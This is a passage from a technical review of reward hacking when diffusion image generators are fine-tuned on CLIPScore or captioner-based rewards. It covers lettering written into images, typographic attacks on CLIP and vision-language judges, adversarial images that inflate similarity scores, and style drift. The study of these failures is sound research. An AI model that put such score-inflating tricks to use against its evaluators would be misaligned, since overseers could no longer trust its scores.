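DDPO then normalises the scores. If one picture in twenty has lettering and scores 0.97 while the others score 0.82, the normalised scores are about +4.4 and −0.2. The update makes every denoising step that produced the lettered picture more likely. Once half the pictures have lettering, the normalised scores are +1 and −1, and training actively discourages pictures without lettering, including any that show six turtles.

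The same mechanism may explain the spelling. As soon as the captioner reads "sixx" as "six", neater letters bring almost no further reward.

### Why counting invites it

The same reward and algorithm improved pictures of animals riding bikes and playing chess, so something about counting must make writing text easier than drawing the right number of animals. Drawing exactly six turtles requires a layout that fits six and no more, and much of the layout is settled early in denoising. A few rough letters need only a corner of the picture. The reward for a correct count is also weak, since captioners may write "a group" and BERTScore probably scores "six" and "eight" as similar.

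Reward training can only reinforce what the generator already produces occasionally, and Stable Diffusion had many chances to learn from its original training data to write words from its prompts into images. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, part of the LAION collection that supplied Stable Diffusion's training data. They found text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all the images, such as book covers, posters and advertisements, the text included at least one word from the caption.

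Newer generators are better at counting, which makes training less likely to favour written text, but they are also better at lettering, which makes it more likely. FLUX.1-dev gets most of GenEval's counting prompts right without fine-tuning, so training has more correct pictures to reinforce. A correct count still adds nothing to the reward if the caption leaves it out.

### Typographic attacks on CLIP

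LLaVA receives its images through a CLIP encoder, and CLIP has the same weakness on its own. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual units in the image encoder that respond both to a thing and to its written name. OpenAI's summary of that work, *multimodal neurons*, describes one unit that responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic character Spider-Man, and another that responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

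Goh and colleagues first stuck handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed CLIP's classification. They then automated the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, by printing a word at the same eight positions on each. An attack succeeded if it made the intended class the most likely one. They did not count photographs already assigned to that class.

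| Printed text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

In one example, adding the word "pizza" to a photograph lowered CLIP's probability for "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised its probability for "pizza" to 83.7%. Goh and colleagues searched for units and class names that made effective attacks, so an arbitrary word would probably succeed less often. The rates in the table come from simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image features, not from the cosine similarity between image and text embeddings.

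### Training captions that repeat the picture

CLIP's loss rewards any clue that picks out the right caption from the batch. If a photograph of a shop shows the sign "Emily's Bakery" and the caption is the same, the network can match them by reading the sign, without recognising the shop. Lin and colleagues call captions that repeat text from the image parrot captions. About 15% of all caption words in LAION-2B appear as text in the matching image, or 30% if slight misspellings count.

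To test whether such captions teach CLIP to recognise text at the expense of other visual content, they trained small CLIP models on sets of three million pairs in which every image contained text. The text alone did little harm. When the captions repeated none of it, one type of model classified 19.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the 20.4% it reached after training on a random sample. When the text in the image covered every word of the caption, accuracy fell to 1.2%.

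Filtering training data with CLIP also makes the problem worse. LAION's developers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. Because CLIP favours images that contain words from their captions, the filter kept a disproportionate share of them. The version of CLIP trained on the resulting collection was even more sensitive to written words than OpenAI's original.

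### From classifier to reward

A typographic attack on a classifier changes which label fits an image best. For CLIPScore training, the relevant question is whether adding the prompt's words to a picture raises its cosine with that prompt. Lin and colleagues measured something close to this by painting over the text in LAION images while keeping the captions the same. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the encoder of the original CLIPScore:

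| Images | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Same images, areas unrelated to their text painted over | 0.326 |
| Same images, all text painted over | 0.297 |
| Images that never contained text | 0.322 |

Painting over the text lowered the score by about 0.029 more than painting over something else did. That is more than the whole gain from Hu and colleagues' training run on CLIPScore, although they used a different encoder. The drop may overstate the effect for typical images, since LAION's filter had selected pairs with high scores and some passed because of their text. For other images, removing the text raised the score.

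They also printed single words on blank backgrounds. The average cosine similarity between such an image and its word was 0.317, about the same as for real captions paired with images that contain no text. A generator could therefore, in principle, get a respectable CLIPScore from lettering alone. Even small lettering could dominate the score.

There seems to be no published case of a diffusion model learning to write its prompt into the image through fine-tuning on CLIPScore. The nearest example is *CLIPDraw* (2021), which adjusts a drawing directly to raise its CLIP similarity with a prompt. Its drawings tend to contain words. For the prompt "Third Eye", shapes resembling "third" and "eye" are scattered over the image. Optimising for CLIP similarity can therefore produce text, but CLIPDraw, unlike a diffusion model, has no trained generator to keep its images close to ordinary pictures.

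The idea that optimising for CLIPScore leads a model to write text into its images is therefore a plausible inference from CLIP's behaviour as a classifier and on existing images. Training on such encoders can also have other effects. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, a fine-tuned CLIP model, the pictures took on garish colours. Hu and colleagues' CLIPScore runs did not test counting, where a model should be most likely to add text.

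### How far newer models follow written words

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with "taxi". Their 1,162 photographs cover 660 objects and 206 words. For comparison, they made a version of each photograph with the writing covered. Models had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

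Across 99 CLIP-type models, which made the choice by cosine, the note lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The results for a selection of models, including vision-language models that answered in words, were:

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 | 98.5% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
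| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The OpenAI encoder in the first row chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. All the LLaVA models that Westerhoff and colleagues tested use this encoder. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA did far better than the smaller version, so a stronger language model can evidently make up for much of the encoder's weakness. However, size does not guarantee good performance, as a 90-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 71.0%.

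For CLIP-type models, patch size made a difference, but model size had no clear effect. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32, which has coarse patches, reached 74.7%, while the larger ViT-H/14, which has finer ones, reached 63.0%. A developer who chooses the larger model because it agrees better with human ratings may get a scorer whose results are more easily affected by text in the image.

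Training data also mattered, in a way that supports Lin and colleagues' account. With the writing visible, a ViT-B/16 model reached 88.7% when trained on an unfiltered web collection and 71.2% when trained on the same collection filtered with OpenAI's CLIP.

These results are encouraging for anyone who replaces LLaVA with a stronger captioner, but they apply only partly to the turtle example, because the *SCAM* test measures whether a model mistakes a written word for the object. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models also understand text in images better. A captioner that reads "six turtles" more reliably may quote it more often, and the quotation is enough to score well on BERTScore recall.

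Rewards based on a vision-language model's direct score have a related problem. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) describes text overlays that can inflate such a model's rating of how well an image fits its prompt. These include a keyword from the prompt, the entire instruction, and even the unrelated phrase "Reference Image". The text was added by hand in that study, whereas a generator in training would have to find it by chance.

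### Removing the text or the sensitivity to it

The simplest defence is to find the text in each generated picture and paint over it before scoring. Lin and colleagues' removal test suggests that this takes away most of the advantage under CLIP. Scoring pictures both with and without their text also provides a check, since a widening gap during training is direct evidence that the lettering raises the reward. Lettering shaped by training is harder to handle than ordinary web text, because a recogniser might miss "sixx ttutttas" while the captioner still reads it, and training would then favour that kind of lettering.

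Retraining CLIP reduces its sensitivity to text in images. Lin and colleagues discarded every LAION-2B image with detected text, applied further quality filters and trained a new model on the remaining 107 million pairs. The average cosine similarity between a word and an image of that word fell from 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP to 0.163 for the new model. ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 63.3% to 52.6%.

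Much of that loss probably comes from having about a quarter as many training pairs. With 12 million pairs each, a model trained on text-free images reached 40.9% on ImageNet, compared with 36.0% for one trained on a random sample. Leaving out images that contain text improved object recognition, but text-free pairs are harder to collect in large numbers.

Swapping such an encoder into a captioner doesn't necessarily make it more robust. When Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted written words better, they found no clear gain in robustness and worse performance overall. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) keeps the existing encoder and intervenes only in the components that respond most strongly to written words. It reports that this substantially improves CLIP's classification under attack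 and the accuracy of several vision-language models on questions about images with misleading text. Neither the retrained CLIP nor this intervention has yet been tested with a generator trained against it.

### Prompts that ask for text

All of these defences cause problems when the prompt asks for text in the image. For "a bakery window with a sign that says OPEN", painting over the text would erase part of what the user requested, and a scorer that ignores letters could not tell "OPEN" from "OPNE". Lin and colleagues found a similar drawback with BLIP, another vision-language model. Training it on images without text lowered its score on TextCaps, a captioning test that requires reading, from 53.7 to 41.5, but slightly raised its score on ordinary photographs, from 115.6 to 116.2.

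A developer could allow text only where the prompt puts words in quotation marks, but "a stop sign" and "a newspaper on a table" imply writing without quoting any. Some prompts also ask for both writing and objects, such as "a cake with six candles and the words 'Happy 6th Birthday'". The requested writing could lead a captioner to report six candles even if the image shows a different number. It is safer to score the candles on a copy with the text painted over and check the wording separately on the original.

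## High-scoring images that do not show what was asked

Besides lettering that people can read, patterns that mean nothing to people can also raise CLIPScore, such as a faint texture spread over the whole picture. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a network misjudge it. Fine-tuning could produce a similar image without anyone intending it, because a pattern that raises the score earns the same reward as a bicycle in the right place.

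### Images outside CLIP's training data

CLIP learned from images on the web, such as photographs, drawings and posters. Its image encoder also produces vectors for pixel arrays that look like none of these, but training did not determine where those vectors should lie. The contrastive loss penalises an image that has a high cosine similarity with every text in the batch, but only if the training data contains such images.

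Random changes to a picture are very unlikely to produce one. For small changes, the change in the score is roughly

$$\Delta r \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \, \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change in pixel value $i$ and $g_i$ is the effect of that value on the score. The original CLIPScore encoder receives 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so $n$ is 150,528. Suppose that all these values have equally strong effects and that a program changes each by the same tiny amount. If it chooses the directions at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{n}$, or 388, times a single effect. If every change follows the sign of $g_i$, the effects add up to 150,528 times a single one. The chosen change therefore moves the score 388 times as far as a random change of the same size, and a person might notice neither. In reality some pixels matter more than others, which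 makes the factor smaller, but it remains large.

### One image for ten paintings

An experiment from 2023 shows how far such optimisation can go when no generator is involved. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that CLIP would match with the titles of ten famous paintings, among them the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica". They maximised the lowest of the ten cosines, so that the image could not succeed by matching only a few titles:

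$$\max_x \; \min_{k} \; \cos\bigl(g(x), f(c_k)\bigr)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the vector of the image and $f(c_k)$ the vector of title $k$. They tried three methods, all on a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP:

| Image | Cosine with the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Each real painting, with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Unrecognisable image, made by following the gradient from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 |
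| Existing picture, changed by at most 15 of 255 brightness levels per value | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Image found by a search that used only the scores | 0.32 to 0.38 |

The altered picture looks much like the original apart from some unnatural patterns, but its CLIP cosine similarity with "The Starry Night" is far higher than the painting's. Limiting the change to 10 levels produced poor results, so the effect needs a fairly strong alteration.

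Freiberger and colleagues explain the high values by the modality gap: CLIP's image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions. Even a photograph that fits its caption perfectly has a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. An image unlike anything in the training data can have a vector between the two regions, closer to many texts at once than the vector of any natural image. In support of this, they found a cosine of only 0.29 between the altered picture and the original, although the two look alike.

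They also moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other and repeated a test on 25 object classes from ImageNet. The unrecognisable image outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes before the shift and 3.2% afterwards. But a new image optimised against the shifted version still outscored 63.2%, so the gap between image and text vectors seems to account for only part of the weakness.

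These images were optimised directly, so they show that mismatched images can score highly, but not how likely a fine-tuned diffusion model is to produce one. Two other findings probably carry over to fine-tuned models because they concern only the scorer. Similar images fooled SigLIP and BLIP, so changing to a newer kind of encoder is not a reliable defence. The images also scored well on related labels they had not been optimised for, so a generator would not need a separate way to fool the scorer for each prompt.

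### Gradients, scores alone and selection

How a developer uses the score affects how easily these images turn up. Suppose that one in a million of the original generator's pictures for the dolphin prompt contains a meaningless high-scoring pattern (an invented rate). A developer who generates 256 pictures and keeps the one with the highest CLIPScore will find the pattern in at most about one in 3,900 batches, because a batch is at most 256 times as likely as a single picture to contain it. This selection doesn't change the generator, so the odds stay the same for the next batch.

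Policy-gradient training, such as DDPO, also learns only from pictures the generator produces. At the same invented rate, 50,000 queries have only about a 5% chance of including one such picture. But training can strengthen the pattern gradually. If a picture with a weak trace of it scores slightly above the others, the update makes that trace more common, and later batches contain stronger versions. Over many rounds, the generator can come to produce pictures it would almost never have made before training.

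A gradient through CLIP does not depend on luck, because it gives the direction of improvement from any starting image. Freiberger and colleagues' results fit this ordering. Following the gradient for 1,000 steps raised the cosine to 0.54. The search that used only scores reached roughly 0.33 on most titles after 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates. It scored some 558,000 images in total, about 11 times the budget of Black and colleagues' DDPO runs.

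The comparison is not quite fair to the score-only search, which could use only images that Stable Diffusion's decoder can produce. But this restriction makes the result more relevant to fine-tuning. Given the right compressed code, the decoder can evidently output an image that CLIP scores highly even though it doesn't show what was asked. The denoising network normally keeps the generator away from such codes, and fine-tuning changes that network.

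### The GLIDE comparison

The best-known comparison with human raters predates Stable Diffusion. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) built a 3.5-billion-parameter text-to-image diffusion model and tested two ways of making its images follow the prompt more closely. The results concern guided sampling, since both methods act during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged.

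CLIP guidance adds the gradient of CLIP's image–text match to every denoising step:

$$\hat{\mu} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c) + s\, \Sigma_\theta(x_t, c)\, \nabla_{x_t}\bigl(f(x_t) \cdot g(c)\bigr)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder, $\Sigma_\theta$ is the size of the noise at that step, and $s$ is the strength of the guidance. Classifier-free guidance, described at the start, exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and uses no scorer.

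Nichol and colleagues trained a CLIP model on noisy images to guide image generation, since the partly generated images it has to score are noisy. They suspected that the public CLIP models gave worse results because they had not been trained on such images.

They first judged the results automatically, with a public ViT-B/16 CLIP that had not done the guiding. For a given level of realism, as measured by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Then they showed people pairs of pictures and asked which one matched the caption better, or which looked more like a photograph. They converted the answers into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

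| Method | Match with caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

The ratings imply that people would prefer classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance in about 62% of comparisons on caption match and 71% on realism, the reverse of what the CLIP score suggested. Nichol and colleagues used the strength that people liked best for each method, so the result isn't due to excessive CLIP guidance.

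Their explanation was that CLIP guidance finds adversarial examples for the CLIP model that does the scoring. The human ratings support the claim that the score was misleading but don't show why. CLIP guidance may also have added recognisable things that CLIP weights too heavily. By the same ratings, people would still prefer CLIP guidance to no guidance for caption match in about 69% of comparisons. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the unguided model as the baseline, this is a real improvement that the score exaggerated.

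Fine-tuning methods that back-propagate through CLIP use the same kind of gradient, so they are open to the same problem, while DDPO never computes that gradient. The inflated score also transferred from the guiding encoder to the scoring encoder, even though they were different networks, so a second CLIP is a weak held-out metric for a generator trained on the first.

Nichol and colleagues also compared GLIDE with OpenAI's first DALL-E, which is not a diffusion model, with and without using CLIP to pick DALL-E's best pictures (the best of 256 in their illustrations). Selection raised DALL-E's share of wins on caption match from 17% to 29% at one sampling setting and from 20% to 31% at another, but hardly changed realism. CLIP was thus useful for selecting among pictures generated without its influence, as expected from the argument about rare patterns.

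### A higher score without the sunglasses

*FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper on image editing, shows the problem in a single picture. Its method changes an existing image to raise a chosen reward while keeping the rest of the image intact. For each image, it trains a small network to adjust the image's compressed code, using gradients that pass through the scorer and Stable Diffusion 3's decoder. The large generator stays fixed, so this is close to optimising the image directly.

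For a request to add sunglasses, optimising CLIPScore raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. Zhou and colleagues then added a second signal from Stable Diffusion 3. They give the model a noisy version of the picture, compare its predictions for a description of the wanted result and a description of the original, and change the picture in the direction of the difference. This produced visible sunglasses but a CLIPScore of only 0.271, lower than that of the failed edit.

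This is one illustrated case of image editing, and it does not show how often a fine-tuned generator would fail in the same way. Zhou and colleagues' averages are less alarming. With CLIP similarity as the target, their method averaged 0.3538 over 300 facial edits, compared with 0.2654 for the next best. It also scored best on ImageReward, which it had not optimised, but second lowest of seven on HPSv2.

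In both the sunglasses example and the GLIDE comparison, the more successful signal came from the difference between a diffusion model's predictions for two texts. A plausible reason is that the diffusion model has learned what natural pictures look like, so its predictions steer the image towards one with actual sunglasses in it, which CLIP's gradient does not do.

### Generators fine-tuned through CLIP's gradient

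Few published runs fine-tune a current generator on CLIPScore alone, and the most informative one was a baseline for another method. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo by back-propagating the reward through the last two denoising steps. The next table shows how four scores changed from the original model when they trained on CLIP alone. ICT also measures how well image and text fit, and HPS and HP predict human preference.

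| Score | Original | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | 0.29 | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.77 | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.26 | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.78 | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200 the reward rose and the other scores stayed about level. After that, both preference scores fell. The percentage changes are hard to compare because the scores vary by very different amounts. For three prompts at one stage of training, Ba and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 for CLIP and less than 0.001 for HP. By step 400, CLIP had risen by about 0.021, which is less than one standard deviation, while HP had fallen by about 0.034, which is more than 30 standard deviations. If those three prompts are typical, the damage was much larger than it looks in the table.

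Ba and colleagues report that when training on CLIP breaks down, textures become pixelated and details deteriorate, so the image looks blurry. The second measure of text match rose along with CLIP, which suggests that the pictures still contained what the prompts named, even though they looked worse. The failure is therefore milder than the unrecognisable images of Freiberger and colleagues, perhaps because training changed only a small set of added weights and followed the gradient through only two denoising steps.

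Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. At the best checkpoint of the CLIP-only run, CLIP had risen from 0.3372 to 0.3554 on a different set of prompts, HPS had also risen slightly, and five other scores had changed by less than 0.3%. However, only 52.63% of the pictures had a higher CLIP score than those of the original model, so a minority with large gains must have produced much of the average increase. Ba and colleagues asked ten people to compare several of their models but did not include the CLIP-only model, so the evidence that its pictures got worse comes from other scorers and the researchers' own description.

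They attribute the problem to reward models that predict human preferences poorly. In their tests, CLIP agreed with human choices 60.30% of the time and HPS 72.88%. But when they trained on four rewards at once, the damage associated with HPS appeared at step 200, while the damage associated with CLIP appeared only at step 600, after they had removed HPS. Because the more accurate scorer failed first, accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot fully explain the problem.

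Another possible factor is how sharply the score changes around a picture. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. It defines sharpness as the drop in reward after a small step of size $\rho$ against the gradient:

$$S = r(x) - r\!\left(x - \rho\, \frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert \nabla r(x) \rVert}\right)$$

If a tiny change to an image removes its high score, the score probably doesn't come from an object in the picture. As Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with the scores of two other preference scorers not used in training, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. HPSv2 is related to CLIP, so the same may hold for CLIPScore, though nobody tested this.

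*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) provides a counter-example. It tuned the newer generator FLUX on CLIP ViT-H/14, among other rewards, using a method that tries to separate the useful part of a reward from the scorer's particular biases. With CLIP, the pictures gained some realism and detail, though less than with the preference scorers, and the researchers saw no reward hacking. Training on CLIP's gradient evidently does not have to produce blur, but because the method was designed to prevent hacking, this result is weak evidence of what plain training would do.

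### Generators fine-tuned on scores alone

Policy-gradient training with CLIPScore has produced fewer reported failures of this kind. People preferred the images from Hu and colleagues' run, which would be unlikely if training had filled them with meaningless patterns. However, the run was short and used an old generator.

Training on the score alone has also produced pictures that fail the prompt with other rewards. *DiffExp* (2025) describes training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on ImageReward, using the running example "a dolphin riding a bike". The model never happened to generate a bicycle, and training changed the style of its pictures without making them match the prompt any better. If every picture lacks the bicycle, differences in their scores can only come from other features.

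CLIPScore seems prone to this kind of failure. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows examples in which several pictures for one prompt get nearly identical CLIPScores. Like Wang and colleagues, it attributes reward hacking to normalisation, which amplifies such small differences. The examples establish that the scores are close together, but the claim that amplifying these differences leads to reward hacking on CLIPScore is inferred from the formula, not from a run on CLIPScore alone.

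Newer generators show stronger damage after long training:

- With Flow-GRPO, according to *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), pictures improved slowly for about 500 epochs before artefacts appeared. The rewards were PickScore and the judgement of a vision-language model.
- *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found horizontal and vertical stripes in pictures from a generator trained with DanceGRPO.
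- In a Flow-GRPO run that rewarded correct lettering, *GRPO-Guard* also found that text took up more and more of each picture until almost nothing else in the prompt survived.

The last of these is plainly exploitation, since more text raised the reward. The artefacts in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization* are harder to interpret. At a given epoch they appeared for almost all prompts, and they could come and go quickly. A pattern that steadily raised the reward should persist, so some of the artefacts may be side effects of unstable updates. *GRPO-Guard* similarly blames a failure of clipping, which is supposed to keep each update small. All of these results concern tuned generators, so the instability could well affect a long run on CLIPScore too, though it need not produce the same stripes or textures.

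### Captioners and images without text

Much less is known about the BERTScore reward. The misspelt number words remain the clearest case of a generator that learned to mislead a captioner, and there seem to be no published tests of whether training on this reward also produces misleading images that contain no text. Freiberger and colleagues fooled BLIP, which can write captions, but they attacked its image–text similarity score, not its captions.

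The BERTScore reward could be more or less prone to this problem than CLIPScore. LLaVA receives images through a CLIP encoder, so an image with a misleading CLIP vector could also lead it to write a misleading description. Hu and colleagues report pairs of images that people cannot tell apart but that receive different rewards. Those differences were accidental, but training could teach the diffusion model to repeat any that reliably made LLaVA write "riding".

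The ordinary BERTScore reward, by contrast, offers no usable gradient through the written caption, which rules out the fastest way to find misleading images. Such images also have less to gain. Under CLIP, the real "Mona Lisa" scored 0.32 with its title and a meaningless image scored 0.55, so optimisation strongly favoured moving away from real paintings. Under BERTScore recall, a misleading picture gets the maximum score if the captioner repeats the prompt word for word. If a correct picture of a dolphin on a bike is captioned "a dolphin rides a bicycle", it already scores close to that maximum, and a meaningless pattern could score only a few hundredths higher.

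The ceiling offers little protection for prompts that the generator cannot yet satisfy. If no picture shows the dolphin on the bike, a picture that merely gets LLaVA's caption to mention it has a large advantage. A reward like that of *PromptEcho* also restores a usable gradient, which makes a direct attack possible again. Researchers could check whether this happens in practice by taking the highest-scoring pictures from late in a run, setting aside those with lettering, and asking people whether the captioner's descriptions of the rest are true.

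## Style drift, plain backgrounds and loss of variety

Fine-tuning also changes things that the prompt does not mention. When Black and colleagues trained with the BERTScore reward, their pictures for prompts such as "a bear washing dishes" became more like cartoons. Hu and colleagues' pictures of animals also took on a cartoon style after DDPO training with CLIPScore as the reward. In most of their pictures for "a fox riding a bike", the background became a single colour, as also tended to happen with prompts about coloured fruit and the positions of objects.

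In some of Black and colleagues' other runs, the reward explains similar changes. Training for small image files removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left, because plain areas compress well. Training on the aesthetic predictor produced artistic drawings, and that predictor was trained on human ratings in which the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. CLIPScore and the BERTScore reward have no such obvious link to cartoons.

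### Three explanations for the cartoons

Black and colleagues' first suggestion was that animals doing chores appear mostly as drawings in the original training data. Suppose, using invented numbers, the original model makes 30 drawings and 70 photographic pictures for "a bear washing dishes". If 15 of the drawings and 7 of the photographic pictures are correct, drawings make up 68% of the correct pictures. Even a perfect scorer with no style bias would then reward drawings more often, and training would make them more common.

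They also suggested that LLaVA recognises the content of simple cartoons more easily, so a correct drawing scores higher than an equally correct photograph. CLIPScore uses no captioner, so a weakness in captioning cannot explain the drift in Hu and colleagues' runs. But LLaVA processes images with a CLIP encoder, so both rewards could share a tendency to score simple pictures higher.

Hu and colleagues accept the training-data explanation and add a third factor, the timing of the reward. DDPO applies the final score to every denoising step, so a high score for a cartoon bear holding a plate also reinforces the early steps that led to a cartoon.

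Accidental credit alone cannot explain the direction of the drift, because it cancels out over enough pictures. Two research groups both saw their models drift towards cartoons, so style and score were probably linked from the start, through the data or the scorer.

The timing may explain why the drift goes so far. In the invented example, 50% of pictures that start out as drawings end up correct, compared with 10% of those that start out as photographs, so DDPO pushes the early steps towards drawings. Better late steps might have raised the success rate for photographs, but the generator trains on fewer of them as they become rarer.

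The explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The original model's drawings are correct more often than its photographic pictures | People label style and correctness before any training |
| Scorer | A correct drawing scores higher than an equally correct photograph | Score pairs that show the same scene in both styles |
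| Reward only at the end | The drift shrinks if training compares pictures that share a style | Change the comparison and keep the data and the scorer |

The first two tests require no fine-tuning, but there seem to be no published results for either reward. The nearest evidence concerns HPSv2.1, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture for a minimalist prompt that came out oily and over-rendered. HPSv2.1 scored it highly, although people gave it a low rating. Adding "realistic" to the prompt before scoring such glossy pictures lowered their scores. A scorer of this type can therefore be biased towards a style, although HPSv2.1's bias may come from the preference data rather than from CLIP.

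Plain backgrounds could help distinguish between the explanations. Prompts like "green lemon" do not mention a background, so anything behind the lemon may move CLIP's single image vector away from the prompt. BERTScore recall does not penalise extra items in the description, so it should favour plain backgrounds less. If backgrounds became equally plain under both rewards, the training data, which may contain many pictures of fruit on white, would be a more likely cause than the scorer. Hu and colleagues report training on the fruit prompts only with CLIPScore, so this comparison is still missing.

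### Comparing pictures with a shared beginning

Hu and colleagues designed their method, B²-DiffuRL, around the third explanation. It combines *backward progressive training*, which starts with the last denoising steps and gradually adds earlier ones, with *branch-based sampling*, which compares pictures that have the same beginning. For each prompt, the program

1. denoises random noise up to step $\tau$, where the part of the process that it is currently training begins;
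2. makes three copies of the unfinished picture and completes each with different random noise;
3. scores the three results and normalises the scores using recent pictures for the same prompt;
4. selects the best picture with a positive score and the worst with a negative one, or only the most extreme picture if all three scores have the same sign;
5. updates the steps after the split.

For a selected pair, the update follows

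$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \left[ \rho_t^{+}\, \hat r^{+}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^{+} \mid x_t^{+}, c) + \rho_t^{-}\, \hat r^{-}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}^{-} \mid x_t^{-}, c) \right]$$

where plus marks the better picture, minus marks the worse one, $\hat r$ is the normalised score and $\rho_t$ is the same probability ratio as in DDPO. Because $\hat r^{-}$ is negative, the second term makes the worse picture less likely.

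Suppose the three copies all turn into cartoon bears and only one bear is holding a plate. The update then favours the plate. It does little to favour cartoons, because the worse picture is a cartoon too. At the beginning of training, the update also doesn't apply to the first six of the 20 steps.

The protection is incomplete, however. In Hu and colleagues' test of groups of three, only 43.0% of the groups that split with 14 steps to go contained both well-matched and badly matched pictures. If the proportion is similar in training, many updates use a single picture with no counterpart in the same style. The split also moves to earlier steps as training proceeds, until the three pictures share only their initial noise and can differ in style. Hu and colleagues say that the middle steps refine style, so even the splits at the start of training may come before the style is fully set.

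### Inception scores before and after training

Hu and colleagues measured variety with the inception score, where higher means more varied. With CLIPScore as the reward, the results were:

| | Animals and activities | Coloured fruit and vegetables | Positions of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.3179 | 1.4133 | 1.3582 |
| DDPO | 1.2886 | 1.3323 | 1.3273 |
| B²-DiffuRL | 1.3127 | 1.3579 | 1.3348 |

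B²-DiffuRL avoided about 82% of the loss that DDPO caused on the animal prompts, but only 32% and 24% on the other two prompt types.

With the BERTScore reward on the animal prompts, Hu and colleagues obtained 1.2842 for DDPO and 1.3112 for B²-DiffuRL. Backward progressive training without the branches reached 1.2926 with the CLIPScore reward, barely better than DDPO, and 1.3014 with the BERTScore reward, more than halfway from DDPO to B²-DiffuRL. The branches therefore mattered much more with CLIPScore than with BERTScore, which the explanation based on shared style does not predict.

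The data and the scorer stayed the same in these comparisons, so the way training compares pictures affects the loss of variety. This supports the third explanation but doesn't decide between the other two, because either could explain why cartoons were linked to high scores in the first place.

How much weight these numbers can bear depends on the metric. The inception score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Bigl( \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl( p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y) \bigr) \Bigr)$$

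where $p(y \mid x)$ gives the probabilities of the labels for picture $x$, $p(y)$ is their average over all pictures, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the first distribution is from the second. With two labels, the score is 2 if the classifier is always certain and each label applies to half of the pictures. It is 1 if all pictures get the same label, but also if the classifier is undecided about every picture. A lower score can therefore mean less variety or less recognisable content.

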